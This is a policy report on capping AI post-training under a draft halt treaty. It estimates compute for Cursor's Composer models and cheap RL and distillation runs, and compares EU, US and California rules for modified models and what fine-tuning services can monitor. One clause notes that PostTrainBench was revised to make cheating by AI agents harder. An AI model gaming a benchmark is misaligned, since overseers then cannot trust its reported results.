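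An outside estimate, *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* (elie, 2026), compares Composer 2.5's compute budget to that of pre-training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat higher than the total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP calculated from Cursor's shares.

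Both figures may be too high. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough to process 70 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. Attention over very long rollouts could explain some of the difference. Cursor may also have measured its share in chip-hours, and RL wastes many of those. But even if the estimate for Composer 2 is ten times too high, Cursor used 18 times as much computing as the draft treaty would allow.

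A capped version of the project would have kept more than 1/180 of the benefit, because returns diminish. During continued pre-training, Cursor's measure of prediction error fell by roughly equal amounts each time computing increased by the same factor, so the early part of the run produced a disproportionate share of the improvement. We don't know how good Composer 2 would have been at 10^23 FLOP, and knowing would help a great deal in judging whether MIRI chose the right limit.

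Between the two versions, Cursor's computing nearly doubled and the model's score on the harder CursorBench rose by 11 points. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, many of which it made by having an agent delete a feature from a working program for the model to rebuild. Another change was to insert written hints at the point in a rollout where the model had gone wrong, which gave it more information than a single score at the end. A compute cap would not have limited either change, though Article VIII's research rules might have covered the hints.

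Cursor now plans to stop depending on released models. With SpaceXAI, it is training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total computing. Cassano said that Cursor had started from an open model because that was the fastest way to give customers something useful. The draft treaty would cap training from scratch at 10^24 FLOP, which would make the strongest released models more valuable as starting points than they are now. The share of computing that a company like Cursor contributes to a model also matters under laws that make the company responsible for the model once it has modified it enough.

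### Gains for a few thousand dollars or less

Small budgets can greatly improve small models on narrow tests. In *DeepScaleR* (2025), a team from the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek derived from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. RL on about 40,000 mathematics problems raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 28.8% to 43.1%. The run used 3,800 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which are older than the H100, and the team put the cost at about $4,500. Even running at full speed throughout, the chips would have performed only 4.3 × 10^21 operations, less than half the reporting threshold.

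Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning can cost even less. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $20 at current rental prices. It used at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.25% of the reporting threshold. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it generate more reasoning before answering.

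The $20 paid only for passing on some of the reasoning ability that a much more expensive model had already learned, and 1,000 good examples were enough to do that. This method, known as distillation, works only if the trainer has access to a stronger model. Under a halt, the strongest available models would roughly limit how far distillation could go, but people with weaker open-weight models could still use it to catch up.

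No small team has published a comparable jump in the general ability of a leading open-weight model. The large gains are in mathematics, coding and other subjects where a program can check the answer, and the base models are usually small enough to fit on a single machine. Narrow gains may be what matters to governments worried about one dangerous skill, but they matter less for a treaty that aims to keep general capability below the frontier.

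### AI agents that do the post-training

Training a model well takes skill as well as chips, and AI agents are starting to supply that skill. Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench to measure how well agents can train models. An agent receives a small open-weight base model, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours, and has to raise the model's score on a given test. It gets no starter code, data or suggested method. The benchmark uses four base models, with 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering mathematics, science, coding, tool use, creative writing and health advice.

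One ten-hour session costs up to $30 in chip rental, plus the agent's usage fees. It uses at most about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so roughly 280 sessions would fit below the reporting threshold.

In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model at writing short Python functions. It found a public dataset, removed examples that resembled the test, and started a training run that was too long and hit its time limit. The agent then cut the dataset to a tenth of its size and tried again. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the fees for using the agent came to $4.62.

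In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 across all the tests, compared with 7.5 for the untrained base models. The developers' own post-trained versions of these models averaged 51.1. Much of the agents' early success came from basic improvements. Showing the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised their average to 18.1, which suggests that many of them had been failing to answer in the right format.

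On some narrow tasks, though, agents beat the developers. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. Official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours, but it has to make a model good at many things, whereas the agent could improve one score at the expense of the model's other abilities.

Scores have risen since, including those of open-weight agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists results on a version of the benchmark that its makers revised in July to make cheating harder. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.0. In the team's own tests, which gave agents extra guidance but a weaker chip, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4. Some of that score came from distillation, since the agent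 used a larger model as a teacher in ten of its runs.

Gao and colleagues also trained a model to be better at training models. They recorded frontier models working on post-training tasks and kept 324 sessions in which the model had worked sensibly and achieved a real improvement. They then used these sessions to fine-tune an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's score in the same tests.

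The team fine-tuned the model on 1,240 examples from the sessions, going through them four times. If each example averaged 100,000 tokens, the run took about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold. Collecting the sessions must have taken far more computing, since each could last five hours and the team discarded many. The treaty's per-run limits would not count that computing as part of the fine-tuning run.

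The agents are weak at improving models in the subjects that matter most for general ability. In March, no agent's models averaged more than 5% on the 2025 AIME, while the developers' versions averaged 29.2%. Gao and colleagues' model scored zero on that test in a shorter version of the benchmark, because few of the recorded sessions on hard mathematics had produced any improvement to learn from. All the target models are also far smaller than the leading open-weight ones, and an agent's ability to tune a 4-billion-parameter model on one chip does not show that it can manage RL across hundreds of chips.

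Companies are already selling automated specialisation. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes a system that adapts DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to a customer's work. Noeri's version scored 40.5% on a test of legal tasks, against 18.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.4% against 35.8% on a test of business operations. Noeri changes both the model and the software around it, so some of the gain would remain under a complete ban on post-training. Noeri is advertising its own product, and it chose the tests.

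The important change for a halt is that more people can do this work. A shortage of people who knew how to use computing for training once made limits on it more effective. An open-weight agent that can choose data, fix a broken training script and judge the result lets people without that expertise do the work, and a government cannot recall the agent once its weights are released.

### How much of frontier progress came after pre-training

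Small runs on small models provide little evidence of how much post-training can improve a strong model. Better evidence comes from frontier AI companies, though they rarely publish how much reinforcement learning they do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any RL (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Models with the same loss differed in capability, though they should be about equally capable if better pre-training explained most progress. Three Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

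OpenAI's models differ more. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both had a pre-training loss of about 0.904, and o3 had about 0.902. On Anthropic's index, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A gain of 22 points with almost no change in pre-training loss is strong evidence that post-training can greatly improve a model, although Anthropic tested the models under different conditions.

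Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's own capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came around April 2024, roughly when the leading laboratories turned to reasoning models and RL. The timing suggests that this turn contributed to the faster progress but does not establish it, because many other things changed in the same period.

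Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for laboratories to adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss. One of Kaplan's objections was that such limits would push developers towards more RL, which might be the riskier way to gain capability. The same objection applies to any treaty that caps only pre-training, and it supports MIRI's decision to cap post-training separately. The comparison cannot show how many of the 22 points would have been gained with 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI had far more computing than that, and may have used many times that amount on o3.

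### A fixed cap loosens every year

If better methods make training r times more efficient each year, then after t years a run at the cap can do what would take 10^23 × r^t FLOP today.

Estimates of r vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite a factor of three. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about six, after putting many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for sixty when the question is how little computing later developers need to match an existing model. A critic replied that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods. This matters because it is easier to match an inefficient model with less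 computing than to improve on an efficient one.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a capped run could do after two years, in today's FLOP | Time until a run equal to today's cap needs no report | Time until a capped run equals Cursor's work on Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^23 | 25 months | 4.7 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^24 | 15 months | 2.9 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^26 | 7 months | 1.3 years |

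The third column is the most difficult for a treaty because the reporting threshold is only ten times lower than the cap. After 15 months at the middle rate, a trainer could do the equivalent of today's largest legal post-training run without reporting it, on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s. Lowering the cap would help only if the treaty also lowered the reporting threshold and the permitted size of unmonitored clusters.

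These rates describe the computing needed to train a whole model to a given level, but nobody has measured the rate for post-training alone. It could be higher, since large-scale RL is only a few years old and people are still finding simple ideas, such as Cursor's hints. It could be lower for someone limited to a fixed set of released models, because some of the measured progress comes from better pre-training data and model designs, which they cannot add to existing weights.

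Anthropic's recent experience suggests that methods now matter at least as much as scale. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. But he also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test which ideas work. A treaty that cut the computing available for experiments would therefore slow the discovery of better methods, even if it didn't restrict research directly.

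Past rates of progress are a poor guide to progress under a halt, because they come from a period when thousands of people worked openly on training methods with more chips each year. The draft treaty would outlaw much of that work. If its restrictions made each advance take twice as long, all the times in the last two columns would double. For a past rate of sixfold a year, it would then be two and a half years before a training run small enough to go unreported could match one at today's cap.

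## When do existing laws treat a modified model as a new one?

No law in force limits how much anyone may post-train a released model, but three sets of rules specify, in FLOP, when a company that trains a model further becomes responsible for the result. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export some derivative models, but the government abandoned it before companies had to comply. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to document their models, manage risks and report incidents. These rules are useful to anyone drafting a halt mainly because they set out how to count post-training and who is responsible for it.

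### The US export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department, published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025. The rule set new limits on chip exports and required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporters to 18 listed US partners could expect approval or an exemption, and most others a refusal.

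The rule did not control published weights. US export regulations generally exclude published information, and the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks for now. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Derivatives needed a clause of their own. Someone who fine-tunes a released model and keeps the result private holds unpublished weights, and the rule counted the base model's training towards the total. If a developer released a model above 10^26 operations, even a hospital's small private fine-tune of it could have needed an export licence. The Bureau therefore exempted derivatives of published models unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a 25% share, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself has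 2.5 × 10^25.)

The Bureau measured the 25% against the number of operations needed to match the most advanced published model on a range of benchmarks using the most efficient published training methods, rather than against the base model's own training. It added that this number should not fall as algorithms improved. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) describes the 25% more simply as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced published model, which would give a higher figure if its developer had trained it inefficiently.

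The two limits are equal when this reference number, N, is 10^26, and above that the 25% share is higher. With N at 2 × 10^26, every derivative could have had 5 × 10^25 operations of additional training, regardless of its base model's size.

Exceeding the allowance did not by itself make a derivative subject to control. The model still had to reach 10^26 operations in total, and a separate exclusion covered any model trained with fewer than N operations. If B is the training behind the base model and E is the additional training, a private derivative came under the licence requirement only if all of these were true:

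- B + E was at least 10^26.
- B + E was at least N.
- E was more than 2.5 × 10^25 and more than N/4.

Suppose the threshold N was 10^26 operations and training the base model had taken 5 × 10^25. A derivative trained with another 4 × 10^25 would have stayed below the threshold, at 9 × 10^25, but one trained with another 6 × 10^25 would have reached 1.1 × 10^26 and been subject to the controls.

The owner of a controlled derivative could also have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights. This exemption made sense in a rule meant to keep secret models from foreign rivals, but in a regime meant to halt AI progress it would reward the owner for giving everyone a stronger base model.

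A second 25% test, this one measured against the base model, applied to companies that the Bureau had approved to build large data centres abroad. According to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), these companies needed permission to train a controlled model outside the listed countries, or to train one as a cloud service for a company based outside them. They could fine-tune an existing controlled model without permission, using up to 25% of its original training operations. These conditions were the closest the rule came to limiting training, but they applied only as conditions of approved status.

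Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). No exporter had to apply the derivative clause, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies the model becomes a provider too. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines published that July.

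Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13 times the post-training cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

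Developers often keep their training compute secret. A modifier who does not know the figure and cannot estimate it uses a fallback:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original model has systemic risk.
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, if it does not.

The larger figure comes from the Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable. The smaller one comes from the guidelines, which treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

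The Commission chose a relative test because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, for example, takes ten times as much computing if the model has ten times as many active parameters. Under a single absolute limit, a company could become a provider just because it had chosen a large base model.

A modifier whose model counts as new must document the modification, but not the base model's original training. It must also adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Some of these duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence. They all apply if the original model had systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. In that case the modifier must also notify the Commission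 within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights.

The Commission treats further training differently depending on who does it. When the original provider trains its model further, the Commission considers the result a later stage of the same model. Moonshot's reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, which produced Kimi K3.1 Pro, would therefore not create a new model for this purpose. Another company doing the same training would have had to apply the one-third test.

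The guidelines are not law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model recalled from the market.

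The one-third test does not seem to have changed in 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the rules for modifiers. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), but the guidelines' download page dates them to 18 July 2025.

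### California's running total

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by stopping pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations and doing the remaining training through reinforcement learning.

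SB 53 has no separate test for people who modify another company's model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing on it to pass the threshold. Suppose a start-up uses 2 × 10^25 operations for RL on a released model that took 9 × 10^25 to train. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, but the start-up performed less than a fifth of those operations. On the most natural reading, the start-up is not a frontier developer. Neither is the original developer, which stopped at 9 × 10^25, so there may be no one with duties under the law for the modified model.

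A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

The EU also adds later training to a developer's total, and its threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. A provider must count the compute used for fine-tuning and other work to improve the model before deployment. If it builds on someone else's weights, it must also count the compute used to train them. This closes the gap in the start-up example, but only if the start-up first crosses the one-third line and becomes a provider.

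### What goes into the count

MIRI's draft treaty leaves open whether a trainer must count rollouts, merged models and work done by other models. Existing rules are more detailed on these points, but they differ from one another.

For the EU's 10^25 threshold, a provider counts the compute used to generate non-public training data, including data it later discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. The guidelines don't mention RL rollouts by name, but rollouts fit this description. A provider that merges two models adds their training compute together. Providers can leave out failed experiments, safety testing and the training of a separate reward model. They may use any reasonable estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

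For models without systemic risk, the count instead includes only the computing that contributes directly to updating the parameters, so rollouts may be excluded. This could matter a great deal to a trainer who discards most rollouts, because generating them then takes up most of the computing.

The Diffusion Rule treated distillation more strictly. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the trainer also had to count the operations that generated the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the trainer had to add all the operations used to train it. For example, Kimi K2.5 was trained with roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it for another 7 × 10^23 FLOP on private output from a closed model would have exceeded the 10% threshold. If the closed model had taken 10^26 operations to train, all of them would apparently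 have counted toward the derivative's total, whereas none would count in the EU.

The Diffusion Rule's approach suits distillation, since the student model benefits from training that someone else paid for. But it would be hard to apply, because the trainer would need to know how much computing went into a competitor's secret model. It would also have missed small distillation runs such as *s1*, whose fine-tuning used a negligible fraction of the computing that went into its base model.

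### Who is responsible when a service does the training?

With a fine-tuning service, the customer decides on the training and the service performs it. In the EU, a company that has a model developed for it and markets the model under its own name is the provider, even if a contractor did the work. So a customer who buys RL on an open-weight model and sells the result, rather than the service, would normally apply the one-third test.

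The law is less clear for proprietary models. The European Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the original provider has modified the model, and an important factor is who controls the weights. OpenAI keeps the weights of models fine-tuned on its platform. If that makes OpenAI the modifier, the customer's training is part of the lifecycle of OpenAI's own model, and nobody becomes a new provider.

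The Diffusion Rule gave cloud providers some responsibility for their customers' exports. A provider that helped a foreign-owned customer train a controlled model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it. If the customer then exported it without a licence, the provider might have aided a violation. SB 53 covers anyone who trains a frontier model or initiates its training, which could describe either the provider or the customer.

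### Three projects under the rules

For the hospital described earlier, a LoRA fine-tune of Ergo on 100 million tokens of clinical notes takes about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP, at 4 FLOP per active parameter per token.

In the second case, DeepScaleR, the Berkeley team used at most 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP for RL on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The Commission's annex puts the original training of one model of about that size at 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

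Composer 2.5 used much more compute. By the earlier estimate, Cursor added about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to a base model trained with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of about 4 × 10^25.

| Rule | Test | Hospital's LoRA fine-tune | Berkeley's RL run | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | At least 10^26 in total, with additional training above 2.5 × 10^25 or the 25% share, whichever is higher | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed, because the total is below 10^26 |
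| EU test for modifiers | More than a third of the original training | Not a provider | Not a provider (under 3%) | Provider (over 500%) |
| EU systemic-risk threshold | More than 10^25 in total | No duties, because the hospital is not a provider | No duties, because the team is not a provider | Probably has systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 in total, including later training | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

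The hospital would get the same answers even if its project were a thousand times larger. The hospital may not know how much computing Amazon used to train Ergo, but its own run is less than 0.1% of the lower EU fallback figure. The Berkeley run is about a twelfth of the size that would make the team a provider. Ordinary academic and business fine-tuning is far below all these thresholds.

By Cursor's own figures, Composer 2.5 exceeds the one-third threshold above which a modifier becomes a provider, so no FLOP estimate is needed. Cursor's share of the compute was nearly six times the base model's. For Composer 2 the ratio was three to one, which is still nine times the threshold. If Cursor measured its share in chip-hours, the true ratio could be lower, but it would have to be far lower to change the result.

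Cursor would therefore have a provider's duties for Composer 2.5 if it offers the model to customers in the EU. Selling the model only as part of its code editor would not exempt Cursor, because the Act also covers models inside products. Cursor is less certain to have the heavier duties for systemic risk, which do depend on the total compute. If the estimate of Cursor's contribution is more than about eight times too high, the total falls below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

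Neither of the two US rules would cover Composer 2.5. Its additional training is above the Diffusion Rule's figure of 2.5 × 10^25, but its total is less than half of 10^26. Cursor's next model, which it is training from scratch with ten times as much total computing, would total about 4 × 10^26 and come under SB 53. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit Composer 2.5.

### Why the answers differ

A relative test allows more additional training on a base model that took more compute to train. An RL run of 10^23 FLOP, exactly MIRI's cap, would equal more than 60% of the compute used to train Berkeley's small model, so the team would become a provider in the EU. The same run on Kimi K2.5 would equal less than 2% of the original training compute, and nobody would have any new duties. But a regime meant to keep general capability below the frontier should be stricter about the run on Kimi, because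 it starts from a far more capable model.

The allowance also depends on how efficiently the original developer worked. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B in 2024. A company could add more than 10^25 FLOP to that model without becoming a provider. This is six times as much as it could add to Kimi K2.5, a newer and stronger model. The Commission's argument for a relative test holds when two models differ only in size, but not when one developer used better methods.

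Absolute tests treat all base models alike, but they weaken as methods improve. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then two years after a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer can match the models the legislature had in mind with about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. There are already signs of this. If SB 53 counts compute the way Kaplan does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" in California, even though some set records. State officials must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. In the EU, the Commission can itself adjust the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

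The Diffusion Rule combined the two approaches. Its allowance would have grown as open-weight models improved, so that companies could always do some private work on the best of them. Under a halt, the permitted amount of training would instead need to fall as each FLOP became more productive.

None of the thresholds measures what the additional training achieved. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, reports cases in which institutions quickly and materially changed an open-weight model's capabilities by fine-tuning it on fairly small datasets. The $20 *s1* run would also fall far below all of the thresholds. The Commission has some room to respond, because its criterion is a significant change in the model and the one-third figure is only an indication, but it would first have to learn that such a model existed.

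Deciding whether a modified model counts as new is harder when several companies modify it in turn. Three companies could each add 30% to the training compute of the version they started from, and the last model would have 2.2 times the original's training compute. If each company compares its own work only with the version it started from, none becomes a provider. The guidelines do not address such chains.

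All the tests depend on records that few people have to keep. To apply the one-third test, someone must know which base model a company used, how much computing went into it and how much the company added. The modifier does this calculation itself and sends nothing to the Commission if it concludes that it is below the threshold. Cursor's case is unusually easy to judge because the company chose to publish its shares of the computing. The Diffusion Rule would have created better records at some sites, because it required approved data centres to log the use of their fine-tuning systems and keep compliance records for five years. Under the rules now in force, the company whose chips ran the training often has the most complete record of a modification.

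## What could a fine-tuning service see and enforce?

A fine-tuning service sees whatever part of the training runs on its own computers, so what it could tell a regulator depends on how it divides the work with its customers. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service does nearly everything itself and keeps the finished model. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker leaves most decisions to the customer, who can also download the finished model. Either company could track how much computing each customer uses. Controlling algorithms, graders or finished weights would be much easier in OpenAI's design. But OpenAI is closing its service, and several of the companies still selling training have adopted Tinker's design.

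### What each design reveals

OpenAI's customers upload their tasks and a grader, then choose from a short list of training methods. They cannot supply their own algorithm. One method is direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference page lists only a few settings that customers can adjust for this method, such as the number of passes through the data.

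While a fine-tuning job runs, OpenAI tests the model at regular intervals on tasks held back from training and stores the tasks, the model's answers and the grader's output. It also saves a copy of the model at each test and keeps the three copies with the best scores. If a customer pauses a job, OpenAI screens the partly trained model for safety before the customer can use it. The customer gets a name for calling the model on OpenAI's servers and never receives the model file.

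Tinker's customers write the training program themselves and run it on an ordinary computer without AI chips. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation, the program needs only a few basic commands, which generate text, work out how the parameters should change, apply the change, and save and load the model. In RL, the program scores the rollouts locally and sends them back with instructions about which to make more likely. Thinking Machines runs the chips and handles hardware failures.

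A standard Tinker request names the loss function, the formula that determines how the examples change the model. Thinking Machines' *API Reference* shows that the request can also include the formula's settings. But customers can write their own formula and keep it private. In the process described on Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* page, the customer's computer receives the probabilities that the model gave to each token and applies the formula. The only inputs to the formula that go to the server are the target tokens and their numerical weights.

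A service can still learn something about a grader it can't see, because to carry out an update it has to know which tokens to make more likely and by roughly how much. In the earlier example of four rollouts, subtracting the group's average turned the scores into +0.4375, +0.3125, −0.3125 and −0.4375. A service that received those four numbers could rank the attempts without seeing the grader. Over thousands of tasks, it could learn a good deal about what the customer rewards, though not the customer's reasons.

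| What the provider sees | OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning | Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account and payment details | Account and payment details, and the customer's own declaration about sanctions |
| Data | All uploaded tasks and all rollouts | Everything the model reads, generates or trains on |
| Grader | Yes | No, only numbers derived from its scores |
| Algorithm | Yes, because it is OpenAI's | The name and settings of a standard formula, but not necessarily a custom one |
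| Computing used | Training time and tokens | Tokens read, generated and trained on |
| Final weights | OpenAI keeps them | Thinking Machines stores them, and the customer can download a copy |

Customers of a service like OpenAI's may also be able to hide the grader from the provider. Microsoft sells reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini on its own cloud and accepts "endpoint-based" graders (Microsoft, 2026). These apparently send each answer to a program on another server. If so, Microsoft would receive the scores without seeing how the customer calculated them.

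A provider may also choose not to monitor what it can see. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company the "right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' activity and content, by software or by hand. The company promises to use the content only to provide the service and comply with the law, and to keep it only as long as those purposes require. Together AI stores prompts and responses by default but lets customers switch this off, according to its *Privacy and security* page. An inspector who arrived a year after a training run might therefore find little beyond billing records, unless the regime had required providers to keep more.

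### The market in late 2026

OpenAI opened its fine-tuning service in August 2023. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. It is now closing the service in three steps, which OpenAI sets out in its list of planned retirements:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used fine-tuning could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not create new jobs.
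- From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to create new jobs.

OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, along with every fine-tuned version of them. A customer who finishes training GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement fine-tuning may have ended already, since it supported only o4-mini. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted that o4-mini had a shutdown date in 2026, and OpenAI no longer lists the model among its upcoming retirements.

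OpenAI cited cost and demand when it told customers it was closing self-serve fine-tuning. It said in an email that newer models follow instructions better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). As a result, OpenAI was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. The quoted text mentions no safety concern, so the closure is weak evidence that a company would give up this business for safety.

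Other large companies still sell training of proprietary models. Sawers reported in May that Google offered it for Gemini and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude. In February, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for existing customers until at least the end of September, and expected to be the only company offering it from April. By then hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through their fine-tuned models. In April, Microsoft made training of o4-mini available from 13 regions of its cloud.

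Fine-tuning services for open-weight models have grown. Tinker launched in October 2025 with 14 models, all from the Qwen and Llama families. According to Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026), it has since added more than 20, including models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, with up to a trillion parameters. Fireworks sells a very similar service in which the customer's laptop computes the rewards. It also offers full fine-tuning, whereas Tinker offers only LoRA. Baseten uses nearly the same commands and lets customers download their models.

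The evidence suggests that companies which still want to train a model have fewer proprietary options and more open-weight ones than they had a year ago, but it doesn't show that all of OpenAI's former customers are moving to open-weight models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports growing demand for open-weight models that companies can customise and run more cheaply. But Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, whom Sawers quotes, says a few companies such as Cursor are training more than ever, while most have stopped training and now improve the prompts and software around a model. None of these companies publishes how much computing its customers use for training.

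A regime loses control over fine-tuned models when customers can download the weights. OpenAI could shut down every model its customers had made by retiring a few base models. If Thinking Machines closed Tinker, however, customers who had downloaded their weights would still have them.

### Identity checks

A service can limit each customer's training only if it knows who the customer is. Thinking Machines requires accurate account details and forbids customers to sell their access keys without permission. Customers also confirm that they are not on a sanctions list, in an embargoed country, or at least half owned by a sanctioned party. The terms don't describe any check of these statements. Thinking Machines announced the end of the waiting list for Tinker in December 2025, and anyone has been able to sign up since.

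A regime could require customers who spend above some level to prove their identity and who owns their company. Without proof of ownership, a customer could open 50 accounts through 50 companies and stay below a limit in each. Both designs could support these checks equally well. The checks would slow sign-up but reveal almost nothing about what the customer was training.

For proprietary models, the original developer can add its own conditions. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires Claude customers to comply with Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries, even though they buy from Amazon. A regime could use the same arrangement to apply one set of conditions across every cloud company that resells a model.

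### A running total of computing

Providers already collect nearly everything they need to count FLOP. Thinking Machines' Tinker service charges separately for the tokens a model reads, generates and trains on (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). The company also knows which model each customer is using and therefore how many active parameters that model has.

Suppose a customer uses LoRA to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 32 billion active parameters. Each month the model generates 10 billion tokens, and the customer trains it on all of them.

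- Generating: 2 × 32 billion × 10 billion ≈ 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP.
- Training: 4 × 32 billion × 10 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP.
- Monthly total: about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

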